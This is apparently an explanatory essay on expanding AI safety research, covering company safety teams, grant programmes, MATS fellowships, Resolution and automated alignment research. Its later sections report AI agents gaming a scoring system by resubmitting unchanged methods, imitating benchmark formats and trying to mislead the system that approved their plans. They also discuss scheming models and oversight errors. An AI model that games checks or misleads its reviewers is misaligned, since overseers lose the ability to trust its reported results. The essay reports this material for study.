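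The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and had made senior staff on other teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied closing the team. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement, in which specialists in separate groups report to one manager. Assessing models for dangerous abilities is research, but there is no mention in either account of the change adding researchers.

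Google planned to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports internal concerns that this would bring them closer to the company's lobbying and make them less independent. Some staff also feared the team would be less able to spot risks in new models. The 2025 headcount listed only 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, so it probably left out most of this team. Like OpenAI's changes, the move reassigned existing staff within the company.

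### The case for and against working inside a company

Access to the newest models and large amounts of computing power is the main reason to do safety research inside a frontier company. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes this argument but concedes that companies have no advantage in many other kinds of useful research, and supports outside work on theory and unusual ideas. Leike gave another reason for working at OpenAI, which was that his team could find out whether its methods were useful by trying to help colleagues align the next model. Outside researchers may first have to persuade a company to try their methods.

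Companies can also pay far more than non-profits. Anthropic's employees own shares with an estimated value of about $44m each on average, though some surely own much more than others. These shares help the company keep its employees, but also give them a personal interest in its success.

Safety work inside a company has to compete with products. In 2023 Leike warned of a situation in which experts are nearly sure that a model is safe, but each further week of checking would cost a billion dollars in lost sales. He also noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made models more valuable, which encouraged companies to invest in alignment. By then, OpenAI's work on aligning its current models had spread to many teams and involved more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred. The Superalignment team, which studied problems that future models might have, never grew beyond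 a few dozen. Outside funders can therefore contribute most by paying for safety research that does not improve a product.

The companies answer that safety work should happen throughout the company. Axios reported in 2024 that Google and Meta had also spread their safety and responsibility staff across other teams, and that critics thought a dedicated team was more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

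OpenAI's dedicated Superalignment team was led by the chief scientist and backed by a public promise, but it still could not get the computing power it wanted. Anthropic's security effort in 2026 had the authority to interrupt product work. Such authority probably matters more than whether safety staff are grouped in one team.

Companies may also discourage their staff from publishing bad news. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI also made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. At the end of July 2024 the company promised not to enforce such agreements unless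 they bound both sides.

OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers in October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company defended its decision, while the researchers said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

Anthropic's August post is evidence that companies can publish bad news. In it, Anthropic admits that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments, and that it accidentally trained models on their private reasoning, which could teach them to hide it. But Anthropic chose what to include, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already disclosed another incident. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR.

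Leike had argued in 2023 that his own team should not audit OpenAI's models, because people easily convince themselves of what they have a motive to believe. He wanted independent auditors to check the company's work. They would need access to its models, and OpenAI could deny them that access unless a law required it.

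## Open calls and fellowships: the UK Alignment Project and MATS

Outside the frontier companies, most attempts to bring people into safety research begin with an open call for applications. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives grants to researchers at universities, non-profits and companies. MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, pairs people who are mostly new to the field with experienced researchers for about three months. Both programmes turned away more than nine in ten applicants in rounds announced in 2026.

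### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project fund on 30 July 2025 with just over £15m. Its British partners were UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and its Canadian partners were the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund also joined. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27m by February 2026. By then OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had joined too. OpenAI's £5.6m was nearly half the increase. OpenAI says its money lets UK AISI fund more of the projects that had already passed review, and gives the company no influence over the selection.

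The fund covers two problems set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to take them. The original call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers who had never considered the subject.

Applicants had six weeks to send a short expression of interest, and UK AISI planned to choose a shortlist within the following week. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. Decisions were due by 19 November 2025. UK AISI announced the grants on 20 February 2026, according to a press release that Granted AI reproduced, though applicants may have heard earlier.

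| Stage | Number | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries | 100% |
| Shortlist | 101 | about 13% |
| Grants | 60, in eight countries | about 7.5% |

The number of countries with a grant comes from GovConExec (2026). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m and averaged £450,000 (£27m across 60 projects). At that average, funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost about £18m more. Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some of them, but UK AISI had already helped to develop them all, so they would be among the quickest projects for another donor to fund.

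The winners came from mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. UK AISI describes three projects in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to act on its own.
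- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember, since a designer can make it forget things in a way that no employer can with a person.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Existing optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

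*Industrializing a small field* names three cryptographers among the fund's grantees. Only one of their grants is explicitly for verification, the subject on which the essay recommends that funders approach people directly. An open call can therefore bring in established specialists, but they decide what to propose.

Such calls still depend on experienced people to read proposals and advise the teams. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and pass over promising projects because they have no time to examine them. UK AISI could use its own alignment researchers as advisers, which most donors cannot do.

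When it announced the grants, UK AISI promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By August, *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. A professor who moves students into a new subject needs some confidence that funding will continue after the first grant ends, and the history of the US National Institutes of Health shows that young scientists can suffer when it doesn't. A smaller fund with a fixed date for each round might persuade more people to move than a large one that may not return.

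### How MATS pairs newcomers with mentors

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) has become one of the main routes into technical safety research. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI. According to MATS, fellows spend twelve weeks on a research project and receive a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing and meals.

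Applicants first choose a broad area such as experimental work, theory or policy. MATS's *Winter 2026* explains that they then apply to "streams", each built around the research programme of one or more mentors. A fellow and mentor usually agree on the project in the first weeks. *Applying to MATS* says fellows then meet regularly with both their mentor and a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan and keep going. Fellows write a research plan and finish by presenting a poster. Some stay on for six months or more, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who asked for an extension.

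An unsigned analysis of admissions at MATS (2026) explains how the programme chose its summer cohort:

1. About 2,200 people applied. A language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.
2. A language model scored the others against set criteria, and about 600 of them went forward.
3. These applicants chose particular streams. The mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

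For experimental work, the score was 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*, where *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical ability and *S* for soft skills. Half of *T* was machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The programme multiplied *R* by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the stream's subject, which put people from other fields at a disadvantage.

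Any such score may be a poor guide to who will be a good researcher. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, part of the same analysis, compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but in three successive cohorts it had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of this weakness is expected, because nearly everyone MATS admits has done well on the test, so it can't distinguish much between them. But if MATS has to choose one applicant in eighteen on this evidence, it surely turns away many who would have done as well as those it takes.

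### How many fellows there are, and what they do next

Zurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows were due to finish such programmes in 2026. The acceptance rates come from Zurek's own research, which was then unpublished, and Zurek gives no basis in the post for the number of fellows. If that number is roughly right, there were three or four fellows in 2026 for every technical safety researcher in the 2025 headcount.

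Both figures are less dramatic than they sound. Some programmes are remote and part-time, and some people complete more than one. People also apply to many programmes. Someone who applied to ten, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one. Zurek adds that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so a low acceptance rate does not always mean a lack of places.

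MATS has published the most about its alumni. It says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded a still-active start-up in the field. When recruiting for an earlier cohort, MATS reported that more than 200 alumni worked at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI and METR. Zurek suspects that other fellowships, especially short or remote ones, place fewer of their people.

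Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship, in which fellows choose among projects that mentors suggest. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% of them have published work from the programme, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. One project found that a model can pass a trait to another model through apparently meaningless strings of numbers, provided both started from the same base model. Newcomers can evidently produce useful results within months when an experienced researcher has already picked a good question.

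It is much harder to say what these people would have done without a fellowship. A programme that admits about one in twenty applicants chooses people who had good prospects of a job in the field anyway. In an older survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one founder wrote that the evaluation company Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought something like its research programme would probably have emerged anyway, but later.

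A newer survey of 123 MATS alumni asked how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was improved research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). According to the survey's analysis, connections and credentials mattered more than skill, which is true if the last three answers are added together. Satisfied alumni were probably more likely to reply. Still, if much of the benefit lies in a reference from someone employers trust, then part of a fellowship's role is to help good people get noticed.

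### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, which summarises impressions without counting how many interviewees expressed each view. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS has an interest in the findings because it raises money by arguing that the field needs more training, but the main finding is not especially flattering to a programme that produces junior researchers.

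The interviewees said that many talented juniors were arriving but that organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Such organisations can't risk a bad hire, so they look for people who can already work alone. They give far more weight to a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate than to a degree or an interview. Juniors without such a colleague have trouble getting into the field, and those who don't get in never become the senior people it lacks. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but could not get permission to add posts.

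MATS divides researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research. Connectors create new lines of research, often by joining theory to experiment. Amplifiers make other researchers more productive by managing people and projects. Employers mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments.

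This forecast deserves some caution, since MATS had not checked the accuracy of the predictions in its similar 2024 report. Interviews with existing employers will also tend to understate the need for Connectors. Most organisations begin with one person's idea and then hire others to pursue it, so few would advertise for somebody with a different idea. But a field that does not know which approach will work needs people with different ideas.

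AI tools have worsened the shortage of senior people in one respect. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and correct bad AI-written code, while juniors often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, coding agents also lower the engineering skill that a newcomer needs to do research. Research taste, which the employers in MATS's interviews found hardest to teach, would then matter more.

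### A model of mentor capacity

A small calculation shows how the supply of mentors limits growth. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published the data needed to estimate them. Suppose that each mentor takes *f* fellows a year, that a share *s* of those fellows become mentors *d* years later, and that nobody leaves. The number of mentors, *M*, then follows

*M*(this year) = *M*(last year) + *s* × *f* × *M*(*d* years ago)

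If 100 mentors each train four fellows a year, and one in ten fellows becomes a mentor three years later, each year's 400 fellows produce 40 new mentors. Once growth is steady, the number of mentors, *M*, rises by the same factor *g* each year, where *g*³ = *g*² + 0.4. This makes *g* about 1.25, or growth of about 25% a year.

| Case | Fellows per mentor each year | Delay | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
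|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 years | 25% | 10 |
| Double the load | 8 | 3 years | 40% | 7 |
| Shorten the delay | 4 | 1 year | 40% | 7 |
| Do both | 8 | 1 year | 80% | 4 |
| Bring in mentors from other fields | 4 | 3 years | 40% | 7 |

The last case assumes that each year the field recruits established outsiders equal in number to a fifth of its existing mentors, and that they start supervising immediately. Departures would slow growth in every case. If 10% of mentors left each year, growth in the starting case would be about 18%.

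Doubling the load halves the time a mentor can give each fellow. If fellows then learn less and only one in twenty becomes a mentor, growth falls back to 25%, and the field has trained twice as many people to get the same number of mentors. Shortening the delay is even riskier, because it puts newcomers under people with a year's experience, who may be able to teach them how to run an experiment but have seldom had time to learn which experiments are worth running. If this halves the share who become good mentors, growth is 20%, less than in the starting case. Outsiders bring years of research experience, but they would also have to learn the subject, so it is optimistic to assume they could supervise immediately.

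None of these cases comes close to the 3.2-fold annual growth needed for a tenfold increase in two years. If fellows take three years to become mentors, none who started today could become one within those two years, so the only new mentors would be people already in training or from other fields.

Four fellows a year is close to what a MATS mentor might supervise now. The summer cohort had 1.2 fellows per mentor, and MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026, so a mentor who took part in every cohort would supervise three or four fellows a year.

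The number of people volunteering to mentor evidently did not limit the size of MATS's cohorts. According to MATS's own records, 87 would-be mentors applied for winter 2024–25 and together asked for 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have places for 80. Kidd wrote in a discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from all of them in summer 2022. MATS might not have wanted all of these applicants to teach.

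This can be true while employers still lack supervisors. Taking responsibility for a junior colleague for several years is a bigger commitment than guiding a fellow for twelve weeks while MATS pays the stipend and provides a research manager. The shortage seems to be worst after the fellowship, when people need a job with someone to learn from. If so, more fellowships alone would mostly increase the number of people waiting for such jobs.

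### Proposals for easing the shortage

*Industrializing a small field* points to a proposal by Boyd Kane to pay for results instead of supervision. Researchers would post open questions on a public website, funders would attach a cash prize to each, and anyone could try to answer them. Newcomers would learn which questions experienced people thought important, and a good answer would help them get a job. Open-source software projects already recruit programmers this way.

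Somebody still has to judge the answers, and Kane suggests that a prediction market could do part of this. A funder would bet that no paper on the question would reach a certain number of citations, and researchers who had written a good one would bet the other way just before publishing it. But they would then wait perhaps a year for their money, and citations tend to favour people who are already well known. A MATS mentor replied that writing a precise question and checking the answers takes so long that he would get more research done by spending those hours mentoring. Researchers competing for a prize also have to pay their own rent for months with no guarantee of winning.

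Bounties are more promising where a result is easy to check. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged that it was worth trying bounties for finding faults in AI systems, similar to those that software companies pay for security flaws. A company can confirm within hours that a prompt defeats its safeguards, but no such test exists for a new theory of why models deceive people.

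Some employers MATS interviewed asked for four-week work trials, which would let a programme assess four or five times as many people, though they would complete less research. Others wanted to observe candidates for longer, because a three-month project often doesn't show whether someone works well independently or only under close supervision. Both requests make sense if a programme runs the short trial first, replacing some of the guesswork in admissions, and then gives the longer period to those who did well.

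A job of two or three years under a senior researcher, similar to a postdoc in biology, would provide that longer period. MATS's extension gives researchers some of this time, but it is still short compared with the time it takes to learn to lead research. To avoid a surplus of postdocs like the one in American biology, safety funders could match the number of posts to the number of jobs they expect to support afterwards. They could also make supervising newcomers part of the work.

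The employers also wanted mentors to describe every fellow in the same terms, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. One complained that every professor calls every student brilliant. MATS mentors already rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* MATS could therefore give employers similar ratings with fairly little extra work. But the ratings would be much less useful if mentors became more generous once they knew that a fellow's job depended on the ratings.

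Kidd thinks the field should do more to produce founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he writes that mentor applications to MATS are growing by 120% a year and fellow applications by 80%, but the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. New organisations would give more of these applicants places to work. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would require growth of 33 to 78% a year. At the current 25%, it would become six times larger.

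Kidd blames the field's culture, in which researchers have higher status and often better pay than people who build organisations. He also thinks the cautious, sceptical people drawn to AI risk are less inclined to start companies. He concedes that he has less evidence than he would like and that, as a founder, he has an interest in the conclusion.

One reader objected that faster growth would attract people who wanted money and status more than the work. Kidd had proposed to keep quality up by setting high standards for grants and training. The reader answered that rejected applicants would learn to look like good candidates, which would make it harder for everyone to tell who was good. The two also disagreed about whether the quality of MATS fellows had already fallen. Kidd pointed to rising mentor ratings and technical scores. His critic thought recent fellows were worse because many could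 not explain why AI might threaten human survival. They were judging the fellows by different standards, so better scores could not settle the disagreement.

The same reader feared that many young founders would sell training environments to frontier companies, which would make models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of the safety field, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought had helped the field. The reader replied that selling training environments had only recently become profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would soon appear.

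Zurek looked for evidence of a shortage of founders and found only anecdotes. No start-up programme had reported a lack of promising applicants. Zurek guesses that at most a few dozen safety organisations start each year, and that perhaps a handful of them achieve much. There is better evidence that organisations struggle to hire senior operations staff, who run finances, recruitment and daily management. Some of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom are suitable.

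MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026, when Coefficient Giving was also looking for founders through Project Tailwind. If the founders are experienced safety researchers, each new organisation takes a mentor from an existing one, at least until it is established, and that mentor may be a poor manager. A founder who has run a laboratory or company in another field would avoid this loss and could hire safety researchers to direct the science.

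## Resolution and the attempt to use AI systems as research staff

AI systems might do some of the research that the field lacks people for. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to use them this way in 2023, when the company's best model was too weak to help. By 2026 AI agents could write code and run experiments for hours on their own, and Resolution, a new non-profit, had raised $160m partly to use them for safety research. But agents produce results much faster than people can check them, so anyone who relies on agents needs a way to tell real progress from work that only looks like it.

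### One large organisation outside the companies

Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at UK AISI and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His co-founder Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. The other founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus. They launched the organisation as Sequent in June 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and renamed it two weeks later because, Irving said, a friend's start-up already had the name.

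The founders aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A handful of research directors would choose their own subjects, hire their own teams and report to Irving. The first subjects include learning theory, the theory of computation, philosophy and scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems stronger than themselves. The founders think any one of these lines of work could fail. They want grounds for confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it, which is a stricter standard than most companies apply.

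Resolution gives several reasons for putting all this in one organisation. Ideas from one subject may fill gaps in another. For example, scalable oversight researchers may design a debate between two AI systems in which honesty is the best strategy, but they would need a theory of learning to know whether training would ever lead the systems to that strategy. Separate groups that compared notes every six months would do so only four to six times if superintelligence arrived in two or three years. A large organisation can also spread the cost of strong security, which companies may require before sharing their newest models, and build tools for automated research that every team can use.

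The arguments about security and tools are convincing, since both cost much the same for ten researchers as for fifty. The argument about ideas is weaker, because the founders' main example is work that UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus did together as separate organisations.

Irving and his colleagues considered joining a frontier company, where they would have had access to its models and seen how it trains them. They stayed outside partly so that they could speak out if they found only obstacles. They also think that safety research in the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that they too would have been pulled into urgent work on current models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he wants negative results celebrated as much as positive ones, as they are in complexity theory, where some of the most famous theorems show why a whole class of proofs cannot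 work.

Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution will receive $108m in any case and another $52m depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The full $160m is about 40% of Coefficient's published AI safety grants in 2025. Even if 80 people cost $500,000 each a year, an illustrative figure, two years of their work would take only half of it. Making the $52m conditional limits Coefficient's losses if recruitment goes badly, but also gives Resolution a reason to hire fast. Coefficient is the only funder so far, and the founders hope to raise at least ten times as much if the first results are good.

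### Hiring in 2026

Resolution grew quickly in its first months. By early August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had merged with Timaeus, found offices and was approaching 30 staff. A July advertisement, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*, gave a figure of more than 60 staff within six months. At that size, Resolution would be within its two-year target range by January 2027, about eighteen months early. It was still recruiting in the autumn, when the same board's *Research Scientist (Philosophy)* gave a deadline of 30 September.

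Most of the public signs of Resolution's progress in 2026 concern money, staff and premises, as expected of an organisation a few months old. They overstate how much the field gained, because many of the first staff already worked on alignment at UK AISI or Timaeus, and their move to Resolution did not increase the number of people in the field.

Resolution admitted this problem when it launched. It said that a shortage of experienced researchers was already making it hard to spend money on new organisations, and that its own recruiting might make the shortage worse. It did not plan to take on researchers who still needed a lot of supervision, and thought this might reduce their opportunities. It hoped that others would create posts for them, similar to postdocs. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a small exception, a stream in which one of the founders supervises newcomers,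 but they work on recruitment and operations.

Other organisations want the same senior people. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new non-profit that also seeks mathematical guarantees of safety, and its founders include cryptographers. If both recruit established theorists from universities, the field grows. Irving hopes to attract mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who have never worked on alignment, and Resolution's pay, well above the academic norm, should help.

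### The proposal for $100m grants

If AI systems can do useful safety research, a funder could buy more of it without waiting for new researchers to finish training. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, proposes that a group design a largely automated pipeline for producing safety work and receive more money each time the pipeline passes a test agreed in advance. The author expects very powerful AI soon, thinks funders should spend $1bn to $50bn a year on safety over the next two or three years, and doubts that ordinary grants could use that much.

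| Stage | Running the pipeline | Staff and other costs | Test for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3m | $2m | A graph shows that more spending brings more safety, by an agreed measure |
| 2 | $10m | $4m | Four more points on the graph, with little sign of diminishing returns |
| 3 | $100m | $8m | Good results might justify $1bn |

Spending on the pipeline rises more than thirtyfold between the first stage and the third, while spending on people rises fourfold. Few existing programmes could grow this way. The author thinks the most obvious candidate for such growth is monitoring AI agents, because one set of AI systems can keep inventing attacks while another learns to catch them. Apollo sells a product based on its monitoring research, so the author has a commercial interest in this choice. Conceptual research, such as working out why a model might scheme, is at the other extreme.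 The author calls it "the holy grail" but finds current models surprisingly bad at it.

Several readers objected. One worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. The post suggests counting the "egregiously misaligned" features that researchers find inside a model, where features are internal patterns that stand for particular concepts. The reader pointed out that a well-behaved model also needs concepts of bad behaviour to recognise it, so a high count might mean very little. Another objection was that $100m was a noticeable fraction of all the money available for reducing existential risk from AI, so success on the measure should correspond to removing a noticeable fraction of the risk. One reply was that funders had enough money to make such grants without taking any from existing organisations.

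The post accepts that every measure might fail in this way, and says that a funder would then have learned something and should stop. But the funder might not notice the failure, because a pipeline that had learned to exploit its measure would produce the same rising graph as one that worked, and the next $100m depends on that graph. An independent test that the pipeline's developers had never seen would be a much better condition for payment.

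Another reader feared that each grantee would work alone to improve its own measure, and thought small teams would make more progress by collaborating openly with academics, companies and one another. Anthropic has since produced a little evidence for this view.

### An experiment with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could correct ten known faults in language models. Chen Yueh-Han did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The faults were sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model is reading), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The researchers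 chose them because public benchmarks already measure them.

For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the other agents' results and a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent tried again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use benchmark data.

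The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved. On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed was

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares. This average falls to zero if any one share does. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would get zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

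The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. For every fault, the method that ranked first also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. These results are good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

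Chen and colleagues also paid 28people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods of their own. They averaged two and a half years in the field, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
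|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 150 scored methods for each fault | 30 ideas for seven faults |
| Time | up to 48 hours, five agents at once | up to 8 hours for an idea |
| Feedback | a score after every attempt | none |
| Cost of labour | about $4 an hour for each agent | $150 an hour |

The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. This probably made a large difference. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and improved every benchmark, but a researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem quickly.

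Choosing the best of 150 attempts also overstates the agents' performance, because the winner is likely to have been lucky in the scoring. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly, the highest would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true value. Testing on the unseen benchmark partly corrects for this in the comparison with the untrained model, but the comparison with people used the original scores. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier companies might have done better than the 28 they hired.

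The difference in total cost is smaller than the difference in hourly rates. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one person cost up to $1,200 for eight hours. Anthropic got 150 tested ideas from the agents for about the price of one untested idea from a person. This is a large advantage wherever testing is cheap and reliable.

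The agents depended on earlier human work and on one another. In trials on sycophancy, removing the literature survey reduced the improvement by almost nine percentage points, and stopping the agents from reading one another's results reduced it by about six. Each figure comes from a single trial, but the second supports the reader's objection to isolating grantees. The agents also tended to settle on whatever method dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach. Starting them from a human idea made no difference to their scores. Asking for unusual methods did produce some, but these had mixed results in the simulated conversations.

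In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the closest the study came to the original Superalignment plan, in which AI systems would align their successors. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The result is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour outside the test than the main experiment's.

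A monitoring system found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of these methods became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done the research, also did the final review of suspected cheating, so the 2.4% would leave out any kind of cheating it fails to recognise.

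### The errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why success of this kind may not extend to the harder parts of alignment. All four wrote the paper at UK AISI, and two of them, Irving and Pfau, launched Resolution the following month. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps researchers decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe to use. They assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning that none is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Their argument then runs as follows:

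1. The programme has to produce an overall judgement of how likely it is that the next agent is scheming. The judgement must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Reaching it involves tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.
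3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI systems do it.
4. AI systems will probably make such errors harder to find. Training rewards them for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those people overlook. Some will be unlike any mistake a person would make. There will also be far more research to check, and some of the arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.
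5. Most sciences correct their errors by trying again. Here, an error could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds it.
6. Researchers therefore need agents that do these tasks well the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them.

The second step is easier to see with numbers, which are again only illustrative. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers test whether it is. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model is not scheming and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, which would make them reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 17%, and another thousand reassuring papers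 built on that assumption would leave it there.

AI systems could write those thousand papers cheaply. Copies of one model share their training and are likely to share its blind spots, so they are more prone to this problem than a thousand human researchers. But human researchers also read the same literature and follow the same fashions, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much worse the AI systems would be.

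The fifth step is the most important, because error correction is the usual reply to worries about unreliable research. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. At times the program learned to beat copies of itself by methods that failed against a person. Its developers saw it lose and corrected the training. Developers tend to notice mistakes that make a system weak, because it performs badly, but they might notice a mistake that leaves a system capable and badly aligned only when the system does serious harm.

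This step depends on how suddenly alignment could fail. If models go wrong in small ways before large ones, companies will have chances to learn, as Anthropic did from its faulty training environments. Irving grants that current models provide some evidence but doubts it will carry over to systems that people can no longer supervise, and nobody can settle the question with today's models.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and chose their ten faults because benchmarks could measure them with little human judgement. They also say that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to check. Despite their success, someone still has to decide whether a better score on a deception benchmark means that a model will be honest in use, a judgement that Bowkis and colleagues think people get wrong.

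### Theory and experiment as filters

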